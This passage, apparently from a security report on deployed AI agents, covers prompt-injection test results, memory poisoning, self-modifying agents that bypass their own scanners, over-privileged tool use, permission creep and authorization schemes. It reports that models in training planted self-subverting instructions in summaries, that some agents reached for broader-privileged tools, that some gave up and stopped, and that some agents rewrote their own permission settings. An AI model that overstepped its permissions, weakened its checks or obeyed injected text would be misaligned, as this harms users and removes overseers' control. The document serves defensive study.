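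The rise from 0.56 to 2.68% probably has a different cause. In the later tests, a classifier that looks for hacking could reroute requests from Opus 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to 57% of the Opus 5 requests that got a valid response. Opus 4.8 is much easier to attack, with a rate of 7.03% in July. Claude Sonnet 5, whose requests were never rerouted, scored 0.31% in the first card and 0.3% in the second.

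The rerouting explains nearly all of Fable 5.1's result. The original attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, but Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests, and none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A company that bought Fable 5.1 for this kind of coding work would mostly have been running Opus 4.8, because a safeguard against a different danger would have rerouted most requests. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the rerouting made no measurable difference.

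The jump to 90.93% came from training the attacker for longer on more varied attacks. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since real attackers don't normally get to practise on the exact deployment, and 200 attempts may attract attention. That is a fair caveat, and 90.93% is not the chance of a real break-in. But the stronger attacker also changed the ranking. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the original attacker but much worse against the stronger one (90.93% against 56.87%). The probes removed four-fifths of the successful attacks on Opus 5 but only about a fifth of those on Sonnet 5, where the rate fell from 19.47% to 15.76%.

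The browser result is the most encouraging, and the news site The Decoder reported it under a headline suggesting that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based injection. For the later browser test, however, Anthropic developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and replayed them on newer models. The test therefore provides little evidence of how auto mode would hold up against an attacker who practises against it.

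### What a clean result proves

Suppose the security team attacks the office agent 300 times on day 0 and never succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For n = 300 that gives 0.99%. The team can reasonably say the success rate is probably below 1%, but an attacker can try many times. At a rate of 1%, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and sending 100 emails costs almost nothing.

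Real attempts are not independent, partly because some scenarios are easier than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single attempt against an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, because some targets failed quickly while others resisted every attempt.

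This weakens the clean result. If the team made its 300 attempts by trying 30 scenarios ten times each, it may have learned little from the last nine tries at each. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 300 attempts count as about 55 independent ones and the upper bound rises from 1% to more than 5%. The team can't estimate ρ from its own data because, with no successes, every outcome is the same. A cautious assessor would therefore count scenarios instead of attempts. Anthropic's 129 clean browser scenarios then give a bound of 2.3%, whereas counting all 1,290 attempts would give 0.23%.

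Adaptive attackers violate the independence assumption more severely. They learn from each failure, so the fiftieth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first, and there is no single p to estimate. The bound also applies only to attacks like those the testers tried. Testers using the original Shade attacker could not have found out what the stronger one could do, however many attempts they made.

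Comparing two versions of an agent takes more data than most teams expect. *Enmo Safety* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without an external defence, on 25 items per benchmark with three runs each. Injection success fell from 8% to zero with the defence, but the 95% interval for the 8% figure was 0 to 18.5%, so the drop is not conclusive. Across all the paper's tests, the final version of the defence fixed three items and broke two, which is no evidence of a difference either way. A team needs about 2,300 independent attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in injection success from 1% to 2%.

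### What carries over to a changed agent

Attacks carry over between models better than clean test results do. In the Gray Swan contest, attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on others 44 to 81% of the time, while attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. Attacks that have worked on a strong model are therefore worth keeping and replaying against each new model.

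Researchers have begun to measure how changing only the model, or only the scaffolding (which many of them call a harness), affects attack success rates. *V3AST-Bench* (2026) kept OpenAI's Codex scaffolding and swapped the model. Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both completed 97.2% of the harmless versions of the tasks, but attacks on them succeeded at rates that differed by 39.3 percentage points.

Changing the scaffolding around a model can matter just as much. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that attack success rates for the same model differed more than fourfold between scaffoldings. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in the Nanobot scaffolding, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes.

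In *ClawSafety* (2026) the overall difference was smaller, with attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeding 40.0% of the time in OpenClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. But the most dangerous route changed. Instructions hidden in a skill (a reusable set of instructions that the agent loads for a task) succeeded 55% of the time in OpenClaw and 50% in Nanobot, while attacks through email succeeded 45% of the time in OpenClaw and 62.5% in Nanobot. An operator who had moved from OpenClaw to Nanobot and kept the old priorities would have focused on skills when email was the greater risk.

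The largest increases in attack success come from a related problem, in which the user makes the harmful request. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) used an adaptive attack that succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-5.5 alone and on 38 to 60% when the same model ran inside scientific agents. This shows that a model's good behaviour in a chat window can disappear inside an agent, though it is not evidence about prompt injection.

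All of these comparisons swap one complete scaffolding for another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which also studied safety in general and not injection, acknowledges that each scaffolding has its own internal prompts, so any measured effect is the effect of the whole scaffolding. An operator who edits two lines of the standing instructions can't look up the likely effect in any of these results.

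Even a single setting can change how often attacks succeed. Switching off extended thinking raised the stronger Shade attacker's success rate from 19.47% to 40.30% on Sonnet 5, but lowered it from 90.93% to 84.94% on Opus 5. Gray Swan had earlier labelled some of its runs "without thinking" when they had in fact used it, because a default in Anthropic's API had changed.

The success rate of prompt injection also depends on the kind of tool the agent uses. VentureBeat reported that 200 injection attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment all failed, while a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the same model operated a graphical interface.

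### The office agent on day 41

On day 41 the operator replaces the model and adds a memory file. The 1% bound from day 0 applied to the old model reading mail, with no web tool and a person confirming every message, so it can't be used for the new model. The team can replay its 300 saved attacks in an afternoon, but all of them had already failed once, so a second clean result would be weak evidence. A better test would combine borrowed attacks that succeeded against strong models with new attempts through the web tool.

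The memory file also lets an injection outlast the session in which it succeeds, because the agent may write the attacker's instruction into its notes and read it again every morning. Suppose the agent meets one attack in each of 100 sessions, each with a 1% chance of success. Without memory, the expected number of compromised sessions is one. If the first success plants a note that works in that session and every later one, the expected number rises to about 37 (the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵏ for k from 1 to 100), even though the success rate per attempt is still 1%.

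*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. One such attack it describes plants false memories through ordinary queries, without direct access to the memory store, and succeeded in planting them 98.2% of the time. Newer benchmarks include poisoned memory, but at least one starts with the memory already poisoned, so it doesn't test how the poisoning happens.

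### Agents that rewrite themselves

A memory file that only collects notes is a mild case. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, study agents that decide for themselves when and how to change, keep the changes between sessions, and choose them according to some measure of success. Such an agent can write a new tool, rewrite its own instructions or reorganise its control loop. Lin and colleagues write the update as

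θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ),

where θ is the agent's whole state (model, memory and prompts, tools, and structure), τ here is the record of what happened during the step, and r is the feedback. An attacker who can influence the record or the feedback can influence every later version of the agent.

f, the procedure that decides which changes to keep, may be part of θ. If the agent's security check is part of its own code, the agent can revise the check too. Even if the agent intends no harm, the process that improves it tends to weaken the check, because a check that often blocks useful work lowers measured success. An assessor who approved the agent on day 0 because it had a working check can't assume that the same check exists on day 41.

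Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent designed to modify itself. All 40 payloads persisted through its self-modification, and its security scanner blocked only one, which apparently got in anyway. The researchers chose the attacks themselves, and these figures cover only Hermes, one of the two frameworks they compared, so the results aren't an estimate for self-modifying agents in general. They do show that an agent's own changes can bypass a running scanner. The researchers also rated 17 of 25 combinations of component and stage as critical with no effective defence, based on their judgement rather than measurements.

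Injected instructions may also come from the model itself. When a conversation grows too long, many agents have the model summarise it and continue from the summary. Willison (2026) describes a report in which OpenAI caught models in training adding instructions to these summaries to subvert themselves. A team that filters only text from outside would not inspect the summaries.

### Defences that revise themselves

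Defences could also adapt when attackers do. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li et al., 2026) presents HARD, a system that changes an agent's scaffolding but not its model. It rewrites the security policy that the model reads and the rules that can block a proposed action. HARD runs the agent against a batch of attacks and collects the transcripts where the attack worked or the task failed. A language model attributes each failure to either the policy or the rules. Another model call then rewrites that part, with instructions to change as little as possible, and the cycle repeats.

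HARD greatly reduces the success rate of familiar kinds of attack. In the paper's results table, the rate falls from 20.5% to 1.3% for indirect injection and from 63.9% to 13.9% for attacks through poisoned memory. (The text gives 1.0% and 6.7% for the same tests.) HARD's advantage mostly shrinks against adaptive attacks. When the attacker kept refining a prompt using the agent's responses, 26.5% of attacks succeeded against HARD, compared with 30.1% against the best handcrafted defence and 36.1% with no defence. These percentages are consistent with a test of 83 tasks, in which case HARD's lead over the handcrafted defence would be three tasks. HARD did better against attacks spread over several innocent-looking steps, with 12.1% succeeding compared with 24.1%. Both tests used attacks typed by the user, so HARD's performance against an adaptive attacker who plants text in web pages remains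 unmeasured.

The defence's effect on usefulness depends on the attack. With poisoned memory, the agent completed far more of its users' tasks than it did without the defence. Under indirect injection it completed fewer, 17.8% compared with 24.2% without a defence. Ruan and colleagues also tried different models as the rewriter, and with GPT-5.5 the agent completed only 7.2% of users' tasks in the poisoned-memory test. Its benign utility was still 94.9%, so an operator who tested the agent only without attacks would have missed the problem.

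Ruan and colleagues assume the attacker can't modify the scaffolding. But HARD modifies it based on transcripts, which contain the attacker's text. An attacker could therefore write text aimed at the model that rewrites the scaffolding, for example by making an attack look like a legitimate task that the defence had wrongly blocked. The paper's experiments don't include such an attack. Until someone tests one, it seems wise to let HARD only propose changes and have a person or a fixed program approve them.

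*Evolution Under Fire* (2026) includes adaptive attackers in the loop that develops the defence. Successful attacks join a permanent test set that later versions of the defence must handle. Its experiments used agents running on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, which are small and old, so the benefit for current models is uncertain. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) argues that the right strictness for a defence depends on the model and the field of work. If so, a defence that evolved around the office agent's old model may be too loose or too strict for the new one.

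### Which changes call for which retests

Because an attacker needs three things, a practical rule is for the operator to check after each change whether new text can reach the model, whether the model may treat text differently, and whether the host now allows more calls. The table applies this rule to the office agent and includes some changes that have not yet been made to it.

| Change | Retest | Office agent |
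|---|---|---|
| New source of outside text | Plant attacks in that source, aimed at every tool that can send, delete or pay | Day 12 |
| New tool definition | Read the new text, then repeat the attacks that involve that tool | Day 20 |
| Wider permission | Rescore old transcripts, counting calls that only a confirmation box stopped | Day 30 |
| New model, or a new rule for rerouting requests | Repeat the full set with an adaptive attacker, through every source | Day 41 |
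| New control loop, instructions or thinking setting | Replay attacks that have worked before, and run the full set if any succeeds or the loop itself is new | None |
| New memory | Plant an instruction in one session and look for its effects in later ones | Day 41 |
| A tool, skill or check that the agent wrote | Test the new version before it goes into service, using a checker that the agent can't edit | None |
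| A stronger published attack | Repeat the full set even if the agent hasn't changed | Any day |

The retest for day 30 takes the least work, because the model hasn't changed. If the model proposed eight malicious messages in the old transcripts and the user refused all eight, the team already knows that "always allow" would have let them through. This works only if the team saved the proposed calls as well as the final outcomes.

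The rule covers changes one at a time, but their effects can combine. The change on day 12 gave attackers a way in through web pages, and the change on day 30 removed the person who would have noticed the invoices going out. A team that tested each change only on the day 0 configuration would have missed the combination, so every retest should use the agent as it currently runs.

The operator also has to know that something changed. Anthropic documents its rerouting, but a supplier could introduce similar rerouting without announcing it, and the model name in the operator's settings would stay the same. A small daily sample of known attacks might reveal a large shift, but not a rise in the success rate from 1 to 2%. At 20 attempts a day, the team would take almost four months to collect the 2,300 attempts needed to detect that rise, and the agent would probably have changed again by then.

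## How permissions accumulate, and how to limit how long they last

The planted hotel page could make the agent send invoices outside the company on day 35 only because a user had clicked "always allow" on day 30, probably to approve one particular email. That click also approved every later message, on any task and to any recipient. Permission creep is the build-up of authority that an agent can still use after the work that justified it has ended.

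### How authority builds up

Many agents have too much authority from the start. They often reach online services through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The service issues an access token that carries scopes, which are permissions such as "read mail" or "send mail". *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope permits a kind of operation regardless of what the operation is applied to. For example, a scope for starting bank transfers lets an agent pay the rent, but also lets it send money to a stranger.

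*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding agent that summarises the open issues in one GitHub repository. The job needs two read-only tools. With GitHub's older type of access token, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository its user can reach. The practice of granting excess permissions predates agents. The paper cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a lower figure for the web as a whole, with 18.5% of OAuth deployments asking for unnecessary scopes.

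Users then add to the initial grant. When a user clicks "always allow" for one action, the host stores a rule that covers a whole class of actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any command that starts with "python", which is close to allowing everything, because a Python script can delete or upload files as easily as any other program.

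An agent can keep permissions long after anyone needs them, because finishing a task doesn't cancel the access token. If an employee connects the agent to a travel site for one trip and the token has no expiry date, the agent can still book flights a year later, and so can anyone who steals the token.

Delegation spreads authority to more agents. When a main agent hands part of a job to a sub-agent, its instruction appears where the user's request normally would. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, this makes every task look as if the user had authorised it. Claude Code therefore checks the task at the handoff, while it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. It checks again when the results come back, because something the sub-agent read may have hijacked it.

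An agent can also gain authority without being granted new permissions, by making a sequence of calls. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) notes that agents chain actions across systems with no single person approving each step. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which an instruction in a public GitHub repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. The user's token allowed both actions, but the user presumably never meant to approve the combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies the same problem across a whole company, where permissions held by different agents can combine across departments.

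### Measuring what is left over

Checking each call doesn't reveal this build-up, because every call can be legitimate while unused permissions pile up. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, instead count the permissions that an agent could use at each step of a task, whether or not it uses them. Let Aₜ be that set at step t, and Pₜ the set that the step actually needs. The total unnecessary authority over the task is

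CSE = Σₜ |Aₜ \ Pₜ|,

where the backslash means "without", the bars count the members of a set, and Σ adds up the steps. One permission that is available for one step without being necessary there adds 1.

The total mixes permissions that arrive too early, stay too long or have no use in the task at all. To isolate the ones that stay too long, let Hₜ be everything that earlier steps needed and Fₜ everything that step t and the later steps need. The authority left after its last use is

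SCE = Σₜ |(Aₜ \ Fₜ) ∩ Hₜ|.

For Yu and colleagues, the direct measure of permission creep is the number of permissions that an earlier step needed and the agent can still use, but that nothing in the rest of the task needs. They also count all the permissions still available after the last of n steps, RPD = |Aₙ₊₁|.

In their example task, the agent reads a file, changes a configuration and sends a message, with one permission for each step.

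| How the agent gets its permissions | Unnecessary at step 1 | At step 2 | At step 3 | Total | Left after last use | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Each when first needed, then kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Each for one step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granting permissions on demand halves the total, from 6 to 3, by removing only permissions that would have been granted too early. It doesn't reduce permission creep, so an operator who watched only the total would wrongly think the problem was half solved.

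Yu and colleagues then applied the count to 12 workflows they had written for file storage, communication and cloud operations. The total averaged 117.33 when the agent had every permission in the workflow's field, 26 when it received all of the task's own permissions at the start, 13 when it received each one on first use, and 0 when each lasted a single step. Permission creep, the authority left after its last use, averaged 0 with single-step permissions and 13 in the other three cases. Limiting the agent to the permissions its task needed therefore cut the total by more than three-quarters but did not reduce permission creep.

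These averages follow from the workflows' design, which has four to seven steps and adds one new permission per step. If nothing expires, there are 0 leftover permissions at the first step, 1 at the second and so on, which adds up to n(n−1)/2 over n steps. That gives 6, 10, 15 and 21 for the four lengths, an average of 13. The replay therefore confirms that the program counts correctly, but it isn't evidence about how real agents behave. The problem does grow quickly with longer tasks, since the total for 20 steps would be 190.

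A small live test used Qwen2 7B, an old and small model, to read an email, draft a reply, send it with approval and archive the original. After the approved send, a planted delivery receipt contained an instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to do so in all 12 episodes that contained the receipt. The message went out in all 9 episodes where the permission to send was still available and in none of the 3 where it had expired, and the agent finished its legitimate work every time. The three runs of each scheme differed only in timing, so the results are closer to one observation per scheme. The permission would also have been active if an injected instruction had arrived before the approved send, and expiry alone might not have stopped it.

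The single-step scheme got a perfect score because the experiment gave the permission system exact information about what each step needed. Yu and colleagues describe this as an upper bound, not something to deploy. A real agent works out its next step as it goes along, so a real permission system has to predict what the agent will need, and will sometimes grant too much or block a call that the task required.

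### Agents that reach for the more powerful tool

Excess permissions would matter less if agents did not use them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do, using 544 scenarios. Each scenario offers six tools that can complete the task, three of which have broader permissions than it requires. To change an employee's manager, for example, the agent can file the ordinary personnel form or write directly to the staff database. The tools with narrower permissions return temporary errors, such as a lost connection.

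Six of the eleven models used a more powerful tool in over 30% of scenarios while an ordinary one they hadn't tried was still available. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Models did this much more often after tools failed. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in 5 scenarios, but used one in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

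Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. In Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, because the user's requests in the scenarios that test for over-privileged choices aren't harmful.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models and tested labels showing how powerful each tool was. With Qwen3.5-397B, the labels cut over-privileged choices from 38.4% to 19.1%. Most of that improvement was only a delay, because the model tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, and then used the powerful tool, although any ordinary tool would have worked on a second call. Combining the labels with an instruction to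 prefer the least powerful tool did better, raising the share of tasks the model completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

A low rate of over-privileged choices can mean that the agent gives up. Without labels or extra instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made such choices in only 1.5% of the scenarios in the rerun, but it completed 19.9% of them, because it usually reported the errors and stopped. The rates also depend on how testers run the model. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 55.9% in the original study to 12.9% in the rerun. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so current agents may well do better. Labels help only if they come from the operator, since a supplier who can poison a tool's description can also understate what the tool can do.

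### How people answer permission prompts

The confirmation box that the office agent lost on day 30 protects the company only if people read it. Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its figure in August 2026 was 97%. We can't infer much from either rate alone about whether users read the prompts. If 3 prompts in 100 should be refused, an attentive user and a user who refuses three at random would both approve 97%.

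People also switch approval prompts off as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

Experienced users' trust in the agent may be reasonable. They interrupted it in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, which suggests they had switched from checking each action in advance to watching the work. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent asks them to approve, so they seem to pay attention when a question looks worth considering.

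Fatigue may also be a reason. In one experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for Anthropic and gave them a coding job without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose, so real developers may refuse more often, but it's hard to explain the decline over a session by anything other than fatigue.

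The two readings are compatible, because an experienced user may be right to trust the quality of the agent's work and still not notice an injected command. Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). None of the common reasons Anthropic lists concerns security. Part of the rise in automatic approval may also be a selection effect, since the users who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to stay.

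Anthropic responded by handing most of these decisions to the classifier in auto mode, which became the default on several plans in August. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. On earlier data from real use, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier. So an agent's effective permissions can grow within a single conversation even when no permission setting changes.

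### Deciding at the moment of the call

Runtime authorization means deciding whether an agent may take an action at the moment it tries to. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) argues that common agent frameworks, by default, treat giving an agent a tool as if it were this kind of authorization. Suppose the office agent tries to email the hotel details to Anna, a colleague. The host sends the proposed call, including the recipient and the text, to a program that decides whether to allow it. This program has to be separate from the model, or an injection that manipulates the model could also change the decision.

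The program then adds context, such as who the user is, what they asked for, and what the agent has read so far. The same call can be safe before the agent opens a stranger's web page and risky afterwards. In *SoK*, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) see a mismatch between fixed permissions and an agent whose trustworthiness changes as it reads.

Next, the program compares the call with a policy and allows it, denies it or asks a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several limits a policy can set. It can restrict which tools the agent sees, allow a tool only when the current step needs it, and limit the call's arguments, the amount of data that comes back and what a sub-agent receives. For the email to Anna, the limit on arguments matters most.

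If the answer is yes, the program can issue a credential that works only for this recipient and expires in a few minutes. It can also revoke the credential earlier, for instance when the user cancels the task. Revocation works only if the mail service stops accepting the old credential.

### Schemes that keep authority small

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks every call against rules about tool names and arguments. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An ordinary program then compares the set of calls allowed before the change, A(P), with the set allowed after it, A(P′). It applies the change automatically only if

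A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, if the new rules allow nothing that the old ones didn't. Anything else needs approval, including a change that removes one permission and adds another. An injection may fool the model that proposes the changes, but it can't widen the agent's authority without somebody's approval. Only 6% of the changes in the tests needed one.

Progent cut the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on another benchmark from 70.3% to 3.9%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In those tests the system automatically approved every expansion of permissions, as a careless user might, so the approval step can't explain the improvement. Most of it came from the initial rules, which alone cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion, the rate was 0%. But the agent ran on GPT-4o, and AgentDojo's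 fixed attacks rarely work on current models even without a defence, so the absolute gain today would be smaller.

Another weakness is that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its rules, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out. Progent also doesn't make permissions expire. In the paper's main example, the agent reads a to-do list from one email, looks up a Slack account, reads recent mail and posts a summary. By the final step it needs only the permission to post, but the rules still allow the three earlier calls. The leftover permissions are fairly harmless in this case because those calls only read data, but they are permission creep by Yu and colleagues' definition.

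*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works with the OAuth scopes services already offer. It arranges permissions in a hierarchy and looks for the smallest set that covers the user's task, which slows the agent by 1 to 6%. Because the scopes are coarse, a task that involves writing to one person may still require permission to write to anyone. PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, avoids this by authorising the particular operations that a task implies, including their arguments. In its tests, which also used AgentDojo, it allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. Deciding what a task implies is the hard part, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

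A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked this against the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30% of the tasks that Xu generated from the table for Microsoft Graph, which covers services such as mail and files, two or more grants were sufficient and none was contained in another. The figure for Google was 3.2%. For example, to read the metadata of a Google database project, an agent can hold a permission that covers 286 operations, some of which change data, or a read-only one that covers 565. Which one counts as smaller depends on whether the operator worries more about tampering or leaks.

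Xu also offered six leading models a choice of grants. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, they picked one that couldn't be trimmed further. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on every one of Xu's measures of risk. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, because a person who sees only a single request can't know that a better one was available.

The Model Context Protocol recommends that an agent start with a small set of scopes and request more when it needs them. This adds little extra authority, since in 98.8 to 99.5% of the 23,448 Google workflows that Xu generated, requesting scopes one step at a time led to the smallest grant for the whole workflow. But the agent keeps each scope after its last use unless the token expires or somebody revokes it, as in the middle row of the table above.

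### Leases, prices and revocation

Elastic least privilege, proposed by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, gives an agent a small permanent baseline of permissions and grants the rest as leases, which expire. More powerful permissions have shorter leases, so the agent might hold read access for up to 60 minutes and write access for up to 20. Each lease draws on a budget that refills over time. When the budget runs out, the agent returns to the baseline.

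The proposal also puts a ceiling on combinations. It forbids any session that brings together untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. The price of a permission rises as a session gets closer to that combination, by the factor

s = 1/(1 − φ),

where φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has. With one of the three elements the factor is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the third isn't for sale. Suppose an agent has read public comments, which count as untrusted input, and wants to fix some code in a public repository. Reading the code has a power of 1 and costs 1.5 units a minute. Writing has a power of 3 and adds a way to send information out, so both together cost (1 + 3) × 3, or 12 units a minute. An agent that reads first and asks for write access only when the fix is ready pays much less, 93 units instead of 240 in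 the example that Parkinson and colleagues simulated.

In the simulated attack, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The budget allows the agent access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, which is long enough to copy them. The ceiling stops the theft because a session that has accessed private data can't write to a public place, even after the permission to read that data has expired. The budget mainly limits how much the agent can read and causes an unusual request to reach the owner.

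Nobody has tested this design with a real agent. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate it and leave open whether agents would respond to prices at all. The guarantees also assume that every route to a service passes through the program that issues the leases. A tool that keeps its own token bypasses that program, so the agent can still use the tool's authority after the lease ends.

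Ending a permission early is harder than letting it expire, because many services check a token once and then accept it until it expires. Usage control, a model that Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu developed in the early 2000s, continues to check authorization during use. If a condition stops holding, for example because the user has left the project, access ends. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, helps to do this across companies. When a company's login system ends a session or detects a compromised account, it can signal the services that rely on it, and they can stop accepting the old token.

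Revocation delay matters more with agents than with people because agents work quickly. GitHub can issue tokens that last an hour. An agent that makes one call every two seconds could make 1,800 calls in that time, or 15 if a revocation signal takes effect within 30 seconds. Even one of those 15 calls could do irreversible harm, such as sending the payroll to a stranger. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend individual approval, or an outright ban, for irreversible actions. They leave measuring the actual delay to a prototype. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues more generally that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such schemes, and recommends that tests report wrongly refused calls, the burden on users and added delay as well as blocked attacks.

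### Day 30, and who may change the policy

Suppose the staff give the office agent 20 tasks a day with five steps each, and two of those 100 steps involve sending a message. From day 30, the agent can send mail without confirmation, even during the 98 steps a day that don't require sending anything. By day 41, an injected instruction could have used the permission at any of 1,078 such steps.

The table applies each scheme to the hotel request and the planted text on day 35.

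| Scheme | Likely result on day 35 |
|---|---|
| Progent | The rules allow messages to the colleague only, so the attacker's message needs approval |
| MiniScope | The agent can send to anyone, but has no permission to search the mailbox for invoices |
| PAuth | The task doesn't imply a message to the attacker, so the call fails |
| Step-by-step scopes | No protection, because the agent collected both scopes in earlier tasks and kept them |
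| Elastic least privilege | After the mailbox search, the ceiling refuses any message that the user hasn't approved individually |
| CAEP | No effect until somebody notices, and then a quick end to the agent's access |

Progent would protect the company only if the operator didn't store the user's "always allow" as a standing rule. Progent lets several parties set standing rules in order of priority, and it applies the rules for the current task only when the standing rules neither allow nor forbid a call. If "always allow sending" became a standing rule, Progent would never check the recipient against the task, so the user's click on day 30 would switch off the protection there too.

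A mailbox holds both untrusted input and sensitive data, so an agent that has read it already has two of the three elements that the ceiling forbids combining. Sending a message adds the third. Under that rule, the assistant could send mail after reading mail only if a person confirmed each message, which is how the company set it up on day 0. On day 30, the user removed the confirmation step that made the combination acceptable, and the host shouldn't have let a user do that alone.

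Someone therefore has to decide who may change which permissions. In the elastic proposal, the organisation's security staff set the ceiling, the agent's owner sets the baseline and the limits on borrowing, and the agent can only request permissions within those limits. If the agent keeps borrowing the same permission, an audit flags it for the owner to consider making permanent. Parkinson and colleagues stress that frequent use is evidence of need, not of safety, so the flag only starts a review. The audit also flags permissions that nobody has used for a while so that they can be removed, whereas "always allow" settings rarely remove unused permissions automatically. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan suggests a similar division for companies, with a maximum for each job role, a narrower selection for the current task, and a list of forbidden combinations.

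For the office agent, this could mean letting users skip the confirmation for messages to colleagues for the length of one task. Only the security team could extend that to outside addresses, and only after looking again at the tests from day 0. This would remove many of the prompts that presumably annoyed the user on day 30, and the remaining ones would be more worth reading.

The agent should not be able to change the policy. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that coding agents can rewrite their own settings when permission checks are switched off. Anthropic's classifier blocks such changes by default, but it is a model and can miss one. It is safer to keep the policy where the agent's credentials don't allow it to write, and to log every change and who made it. An assessor could then see on day 31 that one click had removed the confirmation step.

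## Threat models for a system without a fixed diagram

The office agent's threat model from day 0 covers a mailbox, a calendar and messages that a user confirms. Adding the web tool to this threat model on day 12 takes a few minutes, but working out which attacks the tool makes possible is harder because the agent decides at run time where each piece of data goes next.

### Drawing the arrows in advance

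Many security teams build threat models with STRIDE, a Microsoft method named for six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They start with a data-flow diagram, which shows people and outside services, programs, data stores, and arrows for the data moving between them, including across trust boundaries. The team then identifies which of the six threats apply to each element and picks a safeguard for each threat.

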